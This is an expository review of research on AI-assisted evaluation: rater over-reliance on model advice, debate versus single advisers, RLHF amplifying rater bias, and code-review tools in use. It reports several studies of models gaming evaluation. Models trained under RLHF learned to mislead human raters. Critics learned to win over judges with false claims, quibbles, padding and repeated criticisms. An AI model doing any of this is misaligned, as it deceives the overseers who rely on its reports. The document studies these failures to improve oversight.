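Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured both accuracies on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included judging whether an AI system's message was deceptive, deciding whether a household robot should carry out a plan, answering factual questions, and identifying which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. The researchers looked for tasks on which a model scored below 70% in screening, so that there would be many mistakes to correct. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters, with three raters per item in each of three conditions.

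In one condition, raters worked alone. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into sub-questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Neither kind of help is a critique, but as with critiques, raters have to decide when to believe the assistant.

The table gives the accuracy of the three raters' most common answer. The rows for items the model got right are calculated from other published figures.

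| Help | Items | Raters alone | Raters with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| | Sonnet right | 76% | 84% |
| | Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Sub-questions | All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| | Gemini right | 78% | 89% |
| | Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

In the overall figures, the candidate answers made almost no difference and the sub-questions helped a little. But with either kind of help, raters corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes and approved more of the dangerous plans. On detailed plans that the robot should have refused, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with sub-questions, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

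The overall averages also combine results from very different tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions that required searching. Sonnet had no access to search when it wrote those answers.

Shi and colleagues had hoped that seeing alternatives would help raters notice when the model's favourite answer was wrong. They put the candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence, so raters couldn't see which answer was the favourite. But when the favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% on the chatbot replies. So either the favourite's stated reasons were more convincing, or raters were drawn to the same wrong answer on their own.

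In one deception item, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips and told its manager that it had considered the tips. The answer key classed this report as not deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet's top candidate answer was that the agent had tried to obscure the reason for the trade. All three raters who saw the candidates chose that answer, but with less confidence than the unassisted raters had in theirs.

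### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. The groups also differed in size. On the robot plans, 11 people worked alone and 43 worked with sub-questions.

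But a less able group would probably do worse on both kinds of item. The assisted raters did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong. The most natural explanation is that they followed the model.

The split is approximate because Shi and colleagues sorted items by whether the model answered correctly in a separate test, and that answer was not always the advice a rater saw. Some apparent over-reliance may also reflect errors in the answer key. On one transcript, assisted raters agreed with the model that an AI agent had behaved suspiciously, and their answer counted as wrong under the key. When the researchers read the transcript, they found that the agent had leaked data.

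They also caught two processing errors that would have distorted the results. On one dataset, leftover ratings from an earlier study gave the unassisted condition about seven votes per question and the assisted conditions about three. Larger panels vote more accurately, so assistance looked less useful than it was. On another dataset, the software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of their formatting and almost none of the answers given with sub-questions. This accounted for most of the sub-questions' apparent benefit on that dataset. Anyone who compares assisted and unassisted people should check that both groups have the same number of usable answers per item.

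The unassisted judgements were valuable because people and models made different mistakes. Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the unassisted raters would have been right on 78.0% of items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Nobody knows this in practice. Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing which source to believe across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the rules averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

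### Evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment that varied how much of an assistant's output people saw. For each sentence from a chatbot's answer, the assistant searched the web for evidence, quoted the useful passages, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were right for 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for one person working without help.

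People could still add something on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, because a majority vote of unassisted people judged 71.3% of them correctly and the assistant only 60.5%. Jain and colleagues then recruited ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the assistant, and the other nine saw different parts of its output.

Showing people the evidence, reasoning and verdict together raised their accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate than people working alone when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Overall accuracy on these sentences improved significantly only when people saw the search results with the quoted evidence and nothing else. These people were right 79.3% of the time when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the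 hidden verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, no real difference from the 61.5% for people working alone.

One group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, a debate with one turn per side. The debate didn't help people when the assistant was right or hurt them when it was wrong, and they may have ignored it.

A critique always reveals some of its verdict, since pointing at a line of code implies that something is wrong with it. But it can include an input that makes the program fail, so that readers can run the test themselves. For the `/safedir` example, the critique would include a path in `/safedir_private` and the result. This should be safer than a paragraph of confident reasoning, provided the reader runs the test.

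In a later round, the same pool of people had more practice, and unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence significantly reduced it. Assisted accuracy measured on beginners may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same assistant will affect experienced reviewers.

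### Checking an answer that is usually right

Shi and colleagues' raters spent little time on each item compared with a code reviewer or a referee. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier result that had encouraged researchers, then tested whether longer checking protects people from bad advice.

In that earlier 2022 study, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues looked at 399 of the attempts, all on questions of factual knowledge. People had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly, and they did best when they sent none. This would fit a much simpler strategy, in which people give their own answer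 when they know it and otherwise accept the model's. That strategy can beat both the person and the model, but it doesn't catch the model's mistakes on questions the person can't answer.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions probably also led to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues also found no such pattern in a second task, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time.

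They then ran two experiments of their own. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, describes the first in more detail. In that experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, on medicine, two areas of law and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two options, and the model, GPT-3.5, was right on exactly three of the four. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking with the model. This was a large improvement, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's original answers.

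Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the researchers found no significant overall benefit. But in an exploratory analysis, these participants were clearly more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong.

Some participants also knew they could earn a £6 bonus if the model later became much more accurate by imitating how they questioned it. The bonus made no significant difference, but it was only loosely tied to answering correctly, so a more direct reward might still work.

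For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and knew it was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

People with these questions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so even after doing their research, people were about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer without checking.

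Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though confidence rose less in those cases. Participants' notes suggest why. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. This is another problem of omission, since failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence when you don't know where to look. GPT-4's questions also often pointed people in the wrong direction. When its answer was wrong, experts judged that on average only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth.

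Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple kinds of help and to people without expert knowledge. A programmer checking a bug report can often get a clear answer by running the code, but these participants had no similar way to check an answer about evidence law.

### One adviser or two opponents

The more hopeful evidence comes from experiments in which people heard two AI systems argue over several rounds. The theoretical case for debate depends on an opponent exposing false claims, so these experiments compare debate with a single adviser who argues unopposed for one answer. In most of them, the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time.

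In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked human judges to choose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories. The judges couldn't read the stories, but the AI systems could read and quote from them, and software marked each quotation that appeared in the text. Judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single AI adviser and 88% after a debate between two AI systems.

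The researchers then made the AI systems more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. With LLM judges, more persuasive debaters led to more correct verdicts, but more persuasive single advisers, who had no opponent to reply to them, led to fewer. An ordinary critique that nobody answers is closer to the single adviser. Because the judges were LLMs, this is only indirect evidence about people.

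The results also depended heavily on the verified quotations. LLM judges were most accurate when they saw only the quotations and least accurate when they saw only the arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the side that was wrong. This agrees with Jain and colleagues' finding that people did best with evidence alone.

### Later tests of debate

Two later experiments with people found gains from debate on other subjects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They completed 448 sessions with a debate and 448 with a single adviser. The rows that split the adviser's sessions are calculated from the published counts.

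| Session | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Single adviser arguing for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser arguing for a falsehood | 61% | 37% |

Average accuracy with the adviser hardly changed because a large gain and a large loss cancelled out. When people started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, they gave it up about half the time. Debate's advantage over the adviser was 15 points among people with mainstream views and about 5 points among sceptics, though the 5-point advantage could be due to chance.

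Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological subjects. The debaters had no secret text to quote from, and each person judged only one case. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with a single adviser.

The rise in accuracy after debate is statistically significant, but accuracy started below the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers had recruited people so that about half held a false belief about the general subject. The percentages imply groups of only 92 and 80 people, so the difference between final accuracies of 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs than that it beats a single adviser.

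Small groups of judges voted correctly 62.5% of the time after a debate, up from 43.1% before it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not further improve accuracy. Independent votes preserve differences between raters that discussion can remove.

Debate was less reliable for LLM judges. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while a small open model, Gemma, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most other models' results changed too little to rule out chance. An evaluator who replaces people with LLM judges to save money can't assume a protocol that helps people will also help LLMs.

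Some forms of debate have not helped people either. Jain and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues tested short debates, and neither group found a significant overall gain. Their participants read one statement from each side, with no rebuttals, and some could look things up. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work also found that when debaters have no information that the judges lack, debate has not consistently beaten having the judges answer directly. This matters for code review because the reviewer can usually see the same code as the assistant and mainly lacks time.

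### How often the adviser is right

An adviser who is wrong half of the time makes a weak competitor. Real review assistants can be right much more often, and people's habit of following them then does less damage. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people were right 84% of the time with a truthful adviser and 37% with a misleading one. If they reacted in the same way to an adviser who was right in 70% of cases, their accuracy would be

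0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37% = 70%

which matches debate. Above that point the single adviser would win on average, even though people would still believe many of its mistakes. The calculation probably flatters debate, since people who learned that the adviser was usually right might follow it more readily.

A harder test would therefore let the adviser argue for its own best answer, as ordinary assistants do. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a method of helping human judges had beaten a leading model used as this kind of adviser, and their own two attempts also failed to do so.

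## Training experiments: rewarding approval and rewarding correctness

A slightly biased score may lead an evaluator to rank two review assistants wrongly. Training an assistant on that score can do more damage, because it pushes the model toward whatever scores highly, including reviews that the score overrates.

### How training enlarges a small bias

Suppose raters compare pairs of critiques that make the same claims, and choose the padded one 55% of the time. A reward model that predicts these choices will score padded critiques about 0.2 higher, because 1 / (1 + e^−0.2) is 55%. In a standard idealized description of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the output's reward and *β* is the strength of the optimization, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the model padded half of its critiques before training, the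 share it pads afterwards is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.2*β*))

The share of critiques that show the bias is 55% when *β* is 1, 88% when it is 10 and 98% when it is 20. A bias that moves a preference rate by only five points can therefore appear in almost every critique.

Training reinforces good qualities in the same way, so if raters reward real catches, the model will produce more of them. But training can only reinforce what the model already produces. If the model never finds a certain bug, the probability of a critique that names it stays at zero, whereas the model can pad its critique of any piece of work.

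*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this effect for models that agree with users too readily. Optimization only amplifies a bias towards agreement that is already in the reward. When optimization is weak, the difference in average reward determines which way the model moves. When it is strong, a few outputs with unusually high rewards can outweigh the average and even reverse the direction. Checking a reward model's average scores may therefore miss a flaw that matters later in training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters' working conditions can cause the bias if they systematically shift raters' judgements.

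### Wrong answers that raters accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's output before and after RLHF. They used two small models that are now old. In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. Raters earned more for correct judgements.

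Asking people to rate every output during training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used substitutes. For question answering, they tried a task-specific reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had noticed in a pilot study that raters mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The correlation between this reward and raters' judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different raters (0.63).

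| Training reward | Raters' error rate before | Raters' error rate after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although correctness hardly improved. The last two columns cover only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. Raters didn't put in less effort either. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. After training, the models' wrong arguments were generally more coherent and their faulty programs were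 harder to check.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the true reward, given for a correct answer in one task and for passing every available test in the other. Correctness rose, and raters accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the substitute rewards, but approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the reward did not depend on the quality of the explanations, which were mostly unconvincing and left raters unsure. Someone comparing the models by approval could easily have overlooked the ones that had improved.

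The experiment trained answers, not critiques. A similar effect on critiques is plausible, but these numbers don't measure it.

### What the reward model could see

The question-answering results have a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model was given the passage. The model being trained received only the beginning, and in about 86% to 88% of cases that wasn't enough to answer the question. The reward could therefore favour an argument for being plausible but not for being true. This corresponds to setting *v*, the probability of checking, to zero in the earlier model of raters.

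Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the whole passage. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but no longer gave both models the whole passage, accuracy again stayed close to chance, so access to the passage made a large difference.

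Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings or the run with the task-specific reward, which had produced the rise from 42.9% to 58.5%. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, since it cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length. The length limit may have encouraged dense code that was harder to read, though they doubt that these faults explain most of the programming result.

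A version of the review *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers. They point out that many training systems shorten long texts, and say they withheld the passage to imitate raters who don't have time to read it. Some raters certainly lack the time, but a reward model that never sees any of the evidence is an extreme case, so the original figures are best read as a warning about approval given without access to the facts. When the evidence was available, training on the same kind of preference reward made the model much more accurate.

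### Critics rewarded for convincing a judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic whose judge, unlike most of CriticGPT's raters, had no description of a known error. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human raters. Reward hacking means getting a higher reward by exploiting errors in the reward.

One model, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both to write solutions to difficult mathematics problems, as the solver, and to argue against them, as the critic. A weaker model then read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the share against.

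When the solver was trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's agreement with the correct answers fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy didn't collapse. The highest accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for a solver trained on the correct answers, so the critic recovered about 45% of the gap. Avoiding the later decline is probably worth more than this small gain, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

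The critic earned 0.75 if it persuaded the judge to cast six of its eight votes against a solution, whether or not the solution was correct. One set of instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. It learned to point out real gaps in the reasoning, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem. With a weaker judge, it relied mainly on false claims about the solution.

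The critic also learned to exploit length. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues note that the limits also leave less room to explain a subtle error. They think a critic trained this way will exploit the judge unless something restricts it.

In a preliminary test without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it scored one at a time. Seeing two solutions side by side therefore did not protect this judge from irrelevant differences. Letting the solver reply to the critic improved accuracy with a weakened judge, nearly matching the accuracy achieved with the normal judge and no reply.

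Kenton and colleagues suggest that models learn to persuade so readily because a judge may make the same exploitable errors on every question, while solving each problem takes more specific skills. When they used only a fifth of the training problems, a solver rewarded for correct answers lost more of its performance on new problems than one rewarded by the judge.

### Being right and getting the judge to agree

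The critic in the main experiment was rewarded for winning votes against the solution, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues also used an answer key to train two critics on solutions from a fixed model. They rewarded one critic when its own verdict on the solution was correct, and the other when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its critique. If a critic said that a wrong solution was wrong but the judge still accepted it, only the first critic would earn a reward.

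The critic rewarded for its own verdict learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but the critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was hard to persuade. They caution that the two rewards are not directly comparable, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much harder the second task is.

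Rewarding the critic when the judge reaches the correct verdict is the training equivalent of assisted accuracy, with an AI model in place of the person. This would be the better reward for a review assistant if it worked well. Rewarding the critic for its own correct verdict gives a clearer signal but doesn't teach it to explain the error.

### Floods of criticisms and repeated ones

Rewarding correct verdicts also leaves the text of the critique unchecked. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read two answers, criticize both and say which is better. A model that guesses will choose correctly half the time. When two strong models from 2025 chose correctly, their critiques failed to match people's main criticisms 26% and 34% of the time.

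Wang and colleagues therefore compared each critique with one a person had written about the same answers, using another language model to count the points the two shared. The human criticisms thus served as the list of known errors.

The initial reward was recall, the share of the human criticisms that the model's critique included. Because recall doesn't penalize wrong or trivial claims, the model learned to produce too many criticisms, which raised its reward but made it worse on benchmarks.

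They switched to F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

It is high only when both are high. Precision here is the share of the model's criticisms that match one made by a human. The table gives invented scores for critiques of a piece of work in which a person found two problems.

| Critique | Claims | Claims that match | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
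| Focused | 3 | 2 | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| Flood | 20 | 2 | 100% | 10% | 18% |
| Weak | 4 | 1 | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| Weak, with the matching claim made ten times | 13 | 10 | 50% | 77% | 61% |

The focused critique and the flood have the same recall but different F1 scores. The last row shows that repetition can inflate F1 if the scorer counts every copy as a separate match. Something similar happened late in training, when the model repeated identical criticisms and its responses became extremely long. Its reward for criticisms rose while its choices between answers became less accurate. Wang and colleagues responded by instructing the scoring model to check for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques.

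Before training, recall had looked like an excellent measure. On 49 critiques that the researchers labelled as correct or incorrect, the best version of recall agreed with the labels 46 times and the best version of F1 45 times. Those critiques came from models that had not yet learned to exploit either score. A measure can therefore work well for comparing existing assistants and still fail as a training reward.

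Wang and colleagues repaired the reward by giving credit for a good critique only when the model also chose the right answer. This raised average accuracy across seven benchmarks to 63.4%, from 61.6% when only the choice was rewarded. Both averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, took the method further. Their system first lists the key points that a good critique should cover, then labels each one as matched, missing or incorrect. With *m* matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect points, the score is

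2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

Stating a point wrongly lowers the score more than leaving it out. Repeating a point does not raise the score because the list contains it only once. However, the formula does not count claims that are not on the list, so an invented bug unrelated to any key point would not lower the score.

Li and colleagues also gave this credit only for correct choices, to discourage reward hacking. In one model, removing the reward for critiques raised the share of correct choices with unreliable critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%. A second model's critiques were about as long as those from other training methods, so its better scores don't seem to come from flooding.

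### Rewarding the revision that follows

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) rewarded critics for the revisions that followed their critiques, as the RCO method described earlier did, but checked those revisions against the known answers to mathematics problems. One model answered a question, a critic commented and the first model revised its answer. When the researchers rewarded the critic only for correct revisions, it became over-cautious, spoiling fewer correct answers but not getting much better at fixing wrong ones. Subtracting the original answer's score from the reward led to the same behaviour. This is unsurprising because the critic can't change the original answer, so the subtraction doesn't alter which critique earns the most.

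They then tried giving 1 point for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a correct one and nothing for an incorrect revision. This critic made changes too readily, so it fixed more wrong answers but also risked spoiling more correct ones.

The reason is clearest for a critic that can't tell whether an answer is right. In an invented example, half of the answers are wrong, and recommending a change fixes 30% of the wrong answers but spoils 40% of the correct ones.

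| Reward | Average if the critic approves everything | Average if it always recommends a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for any correct revision | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 for a fix, 0.2 for keeping a correct answer | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The first reward favours leaving every answer alone, and the second favours criticizing every answer. Changing the points changes the balance between missed errors and false alarms, but doesn't make the critic better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Xi and colleagues saw this in training, where each of the three rewards improved the critic's judgement of one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worsened its judgement of the other.

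Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages. The first rewards it only for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. The second rewards correct revisions, but keeps a smaller reward for correct verdicts and penalizes the critic for moving too far from the version the first stage produced. The results below come from a small model on a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Critic | Final answers correct | Verdicts on original answers correct |
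|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Trained to imitate example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Best critic rewarded only through revisions | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL, first stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Critique-RL, second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Critique-RL, both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

After the first stage alone, the critic's verdicts were 9 points more accurate than those of the best critic rewarded only through revisions, but the final answers were no better. A reviser can know that an answer is wrong without knowing how to fix it. Training with both stages gave the most accurate verdicts and the best final answers.

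With a larger model, the lead in final-answer accuracy over the best revision-only critic was 4.3 points on the same problems but only 0.8 points on multiple-choice questions. Xi and colleagues reported the best result from each training run, which may somewhat overstate how well all the trained critics performed.

Another test used the answer key to identify the wrong answers, so the critics only had to suggest improvements. Every critic then led to better results, which means wrong verdicts had been holding all of them back. Critique-RL still did best, so its training had also improved its advice.

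## Code review tools in use: accepted comments and missed bugs

A code review tool can only prevent bugs if developers read its comments and act on them, so companies that deploy these tools track how developers respond. This takes little effort because pull request records already show who replied to a comment and which lines changed afterwards. However, these records don't include the bugs that everyone missed.

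### OpenAI's case for developer approval

Trębacz and colleagues argue that safety measures often fail because people stop using them, even when they work. Developers bypass a noisy reviewer, so OpenAI accepted a lower catch rate to reduce false alarms. Unlike CriticGPT, which OpenAI designed for simpler tasks, OpenAI's reviewer can read the whole repository and run code. When GPT-5 had only the changed lines, it found many high-impact problems but raised many false alarms. Repository access and code execution helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms.

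At OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. More than 80% of the reactions users leave on comments are positive, though this covers only the users who reacted.

The reviewer also comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so OpenAI watches these figures for signs that the model is getting past its own checks. The figures are a weak test of that, because a bug the model overlooks both when writing and when reviewing produces no comment. Fewer useful comments on its own code could therefore mean fewer bugs or more missed ones.

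Code authors know what their code is for, which gives them a big advantage over hired raters. In a talk about the same work, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers hired for the evaluation struggled to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. But authors misjudge comments too. Trębacz had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour of digging that it was right. A busier developer would probably have dismissed the comment, and it would then have counted against the reviewer in the records.

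OpenAI also tests the reviewer on known issues, taken from an earlier reviewer's comments that people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious issues even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. More computation mostly reduced false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the test contains only issues that people had already identified, so it can't show whether a new finding is right. The test also leaves out any kind of bug that the earlier reviewer always missed.

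The most direct evidence of fewer missed bugs comes from OpenAI, which reports that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix. The company gives no figures, and other changes in how its engineers work could have contributed.

### What a comment is worth

Trębacz and colleagues express the aim of the reviewer as a formula for the expected value of a comment:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

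The first term is the probability that the comment is right, multiplied by the harm that fixing the problem prevents. The second is the effort of checking the comment, which is needed whether or not the comment is right. The last is the probability that the comment is wrong, multiplied by the further harm a false alarm does, such as a needless change to working code. The table applies the formula to three invented comments, with harm and effort measured in minutes of a developer's time.

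| Comment | Chance it is right | Saved if right | Cost of checking | Further cost if wrong | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 70% | 60 | 10 | 20 | +26 |
| Typo in a code comment | 95% | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1.4 |
| Possible loss of customer data | 20% | 600 | 10 | 20 | +94 |

For the ordinary bug, the calculation is 0.7 × 60 − 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 26. The typo comment is almost certainly right but still wastes time, because checking it takes more time than it saves. Trębacz and colleagues give the similar example of a typo in a personal research notebook.

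The data-loss warning is the most valuable of the three, even though it is wrong four times out of five. With these costs, it is worth posting whenever it has more than about a 5% chance of being right. But developers who judged every comment correctly would accept only 20% of these warnings, compared with 95% of the typo comments. A company that tuned its reviewer to raise the acceptance rate would keep the typo comments and drop the warnings, although the formula recommends the opposite.

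A comment's value also depends heavily on how easily developers can check it. If the ordinary bug took an hour to confirm instead of 10 minutes, as in Trębacz's own experience, its expected value would fall from +26 to −24. A failing test or a precise line number can therefore make a comment worthwhile without making it more accurate.

The formula helps decide whether to post a finding, but it can't help with a bug the reviewer never noticed, because there is no comment to evaluate.

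### DoorDash's argument against relying on acceptance

The delivery company DoorDash built DashBench (2026) to measure what its own review tool misses. It argues that acceptance data fill only two of the four cells in the usual table of outcomes:

| | Tool comments | Tool stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Real problem | Accepted comment | Missed bug, not recorded |
| No real problem | Rejected comment | Correct silence, not recorded |

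Even recorded acceptances and rejections don't always show whether a comment was correct. A developer may reject a correct comment because the change is urgent, the fix would be too invasive, or someone has already dealt with the problem another way. Developers also accept some weak claims.

DoorDash narrowed about 1,000 past pull requests to 105 for its main comparison, looking for some with real problems, some with almost none, and some that engineers had later reverted or urgently fixed. It asked the engineers who had written the code to label which findings were real, then compared their labels with the original findings and an AI judge's verdicts. Where these disagreed, people re-examined the evidence and decided, and DoorDash used the settled cases to calibrate the judge. The engineers' labels were often wrong, and their attention declined quickly on complex cases, even when they had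 written or reviewed the code themselves.

The table compares DoorDash's production reviewer with GPT-5.5 reviewing in a single pass. The production reviewer uses one Claude model to look for suspicious areas and a stronger one to investigate them. The counts by severity are calculated from published percentages. The weighted scores count a critical issue as 4, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5.

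| | DoorDash's reviewer | GPT-5.5, single pass |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 611 | 200 |
| Findings that were real | 504 (82%) | 164 (82%) |
| Weighted precision | 87.0% | 84.1% |
| Weighted recall | 53.6% | 30.7% |
| Critical issues found, of 40 | 25 | 15 |
| High-severity issues found, of 136 | 68 | 76 |
| Medium-severity issues found, of 271 | 145 | 55 |
| Low-severity issues found, of 385 | 198 | 16 |
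| Cost per pull request | $3.91 | $0.75 |

If developers accepted every real finding and rejected the rest, both reviewers would have an acceptance rate of 82%. The total number of accepted comments would show that one reviewer had found far more real problems than the other, but not how many either had missed.

Most of the gap in weighted recall comes from medium- and low-severity issues, which a single recall figure does not show. On critical and high-severity issues combined, the two reviewers are almost level, at 52.8% and 51.7%. A team that cares only about serious bugs might reasonably choose GPT-5.5 at a fifth of the price, unless the ten extra critical issues the other reviewer catches matter more to it than the eight extra high-severity issues GPT-5.5 catches.

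Precision was a poor predictor of recall across the ten configurations DoorDash tested. The configuration with the highest weighted precision (92.2%) had the lowest weighted recall (18.0%).

DoorDash designed both the benchmark and one of the reviewers, which calls for caution, although another combination of models beat its production reviewer with a weighted recall of 65.2%. The recall figures are also probably too high in absolute terms, because the list of real issues leaves out any bug that no person or tool reported.

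### Useful comments that miss the known bug

Pereira and colleagues measured usefulness and bug detection on the same comments. They ran nine review systems on 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a bug that maintainers later fixed. A comment counted as useful if it identified that bug or made any other valid point. Four language models each reviewed the code both in a single pass and with self-reflection, in which the model looks again for bugs it missed and revises its review. The ninth system was Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google.

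| System | Known bugs found, single pass | Known bugs found, with self-reflection | Useful comments, single pass | Useful comments, with self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 86.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 53.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | – | 78.0% | – |

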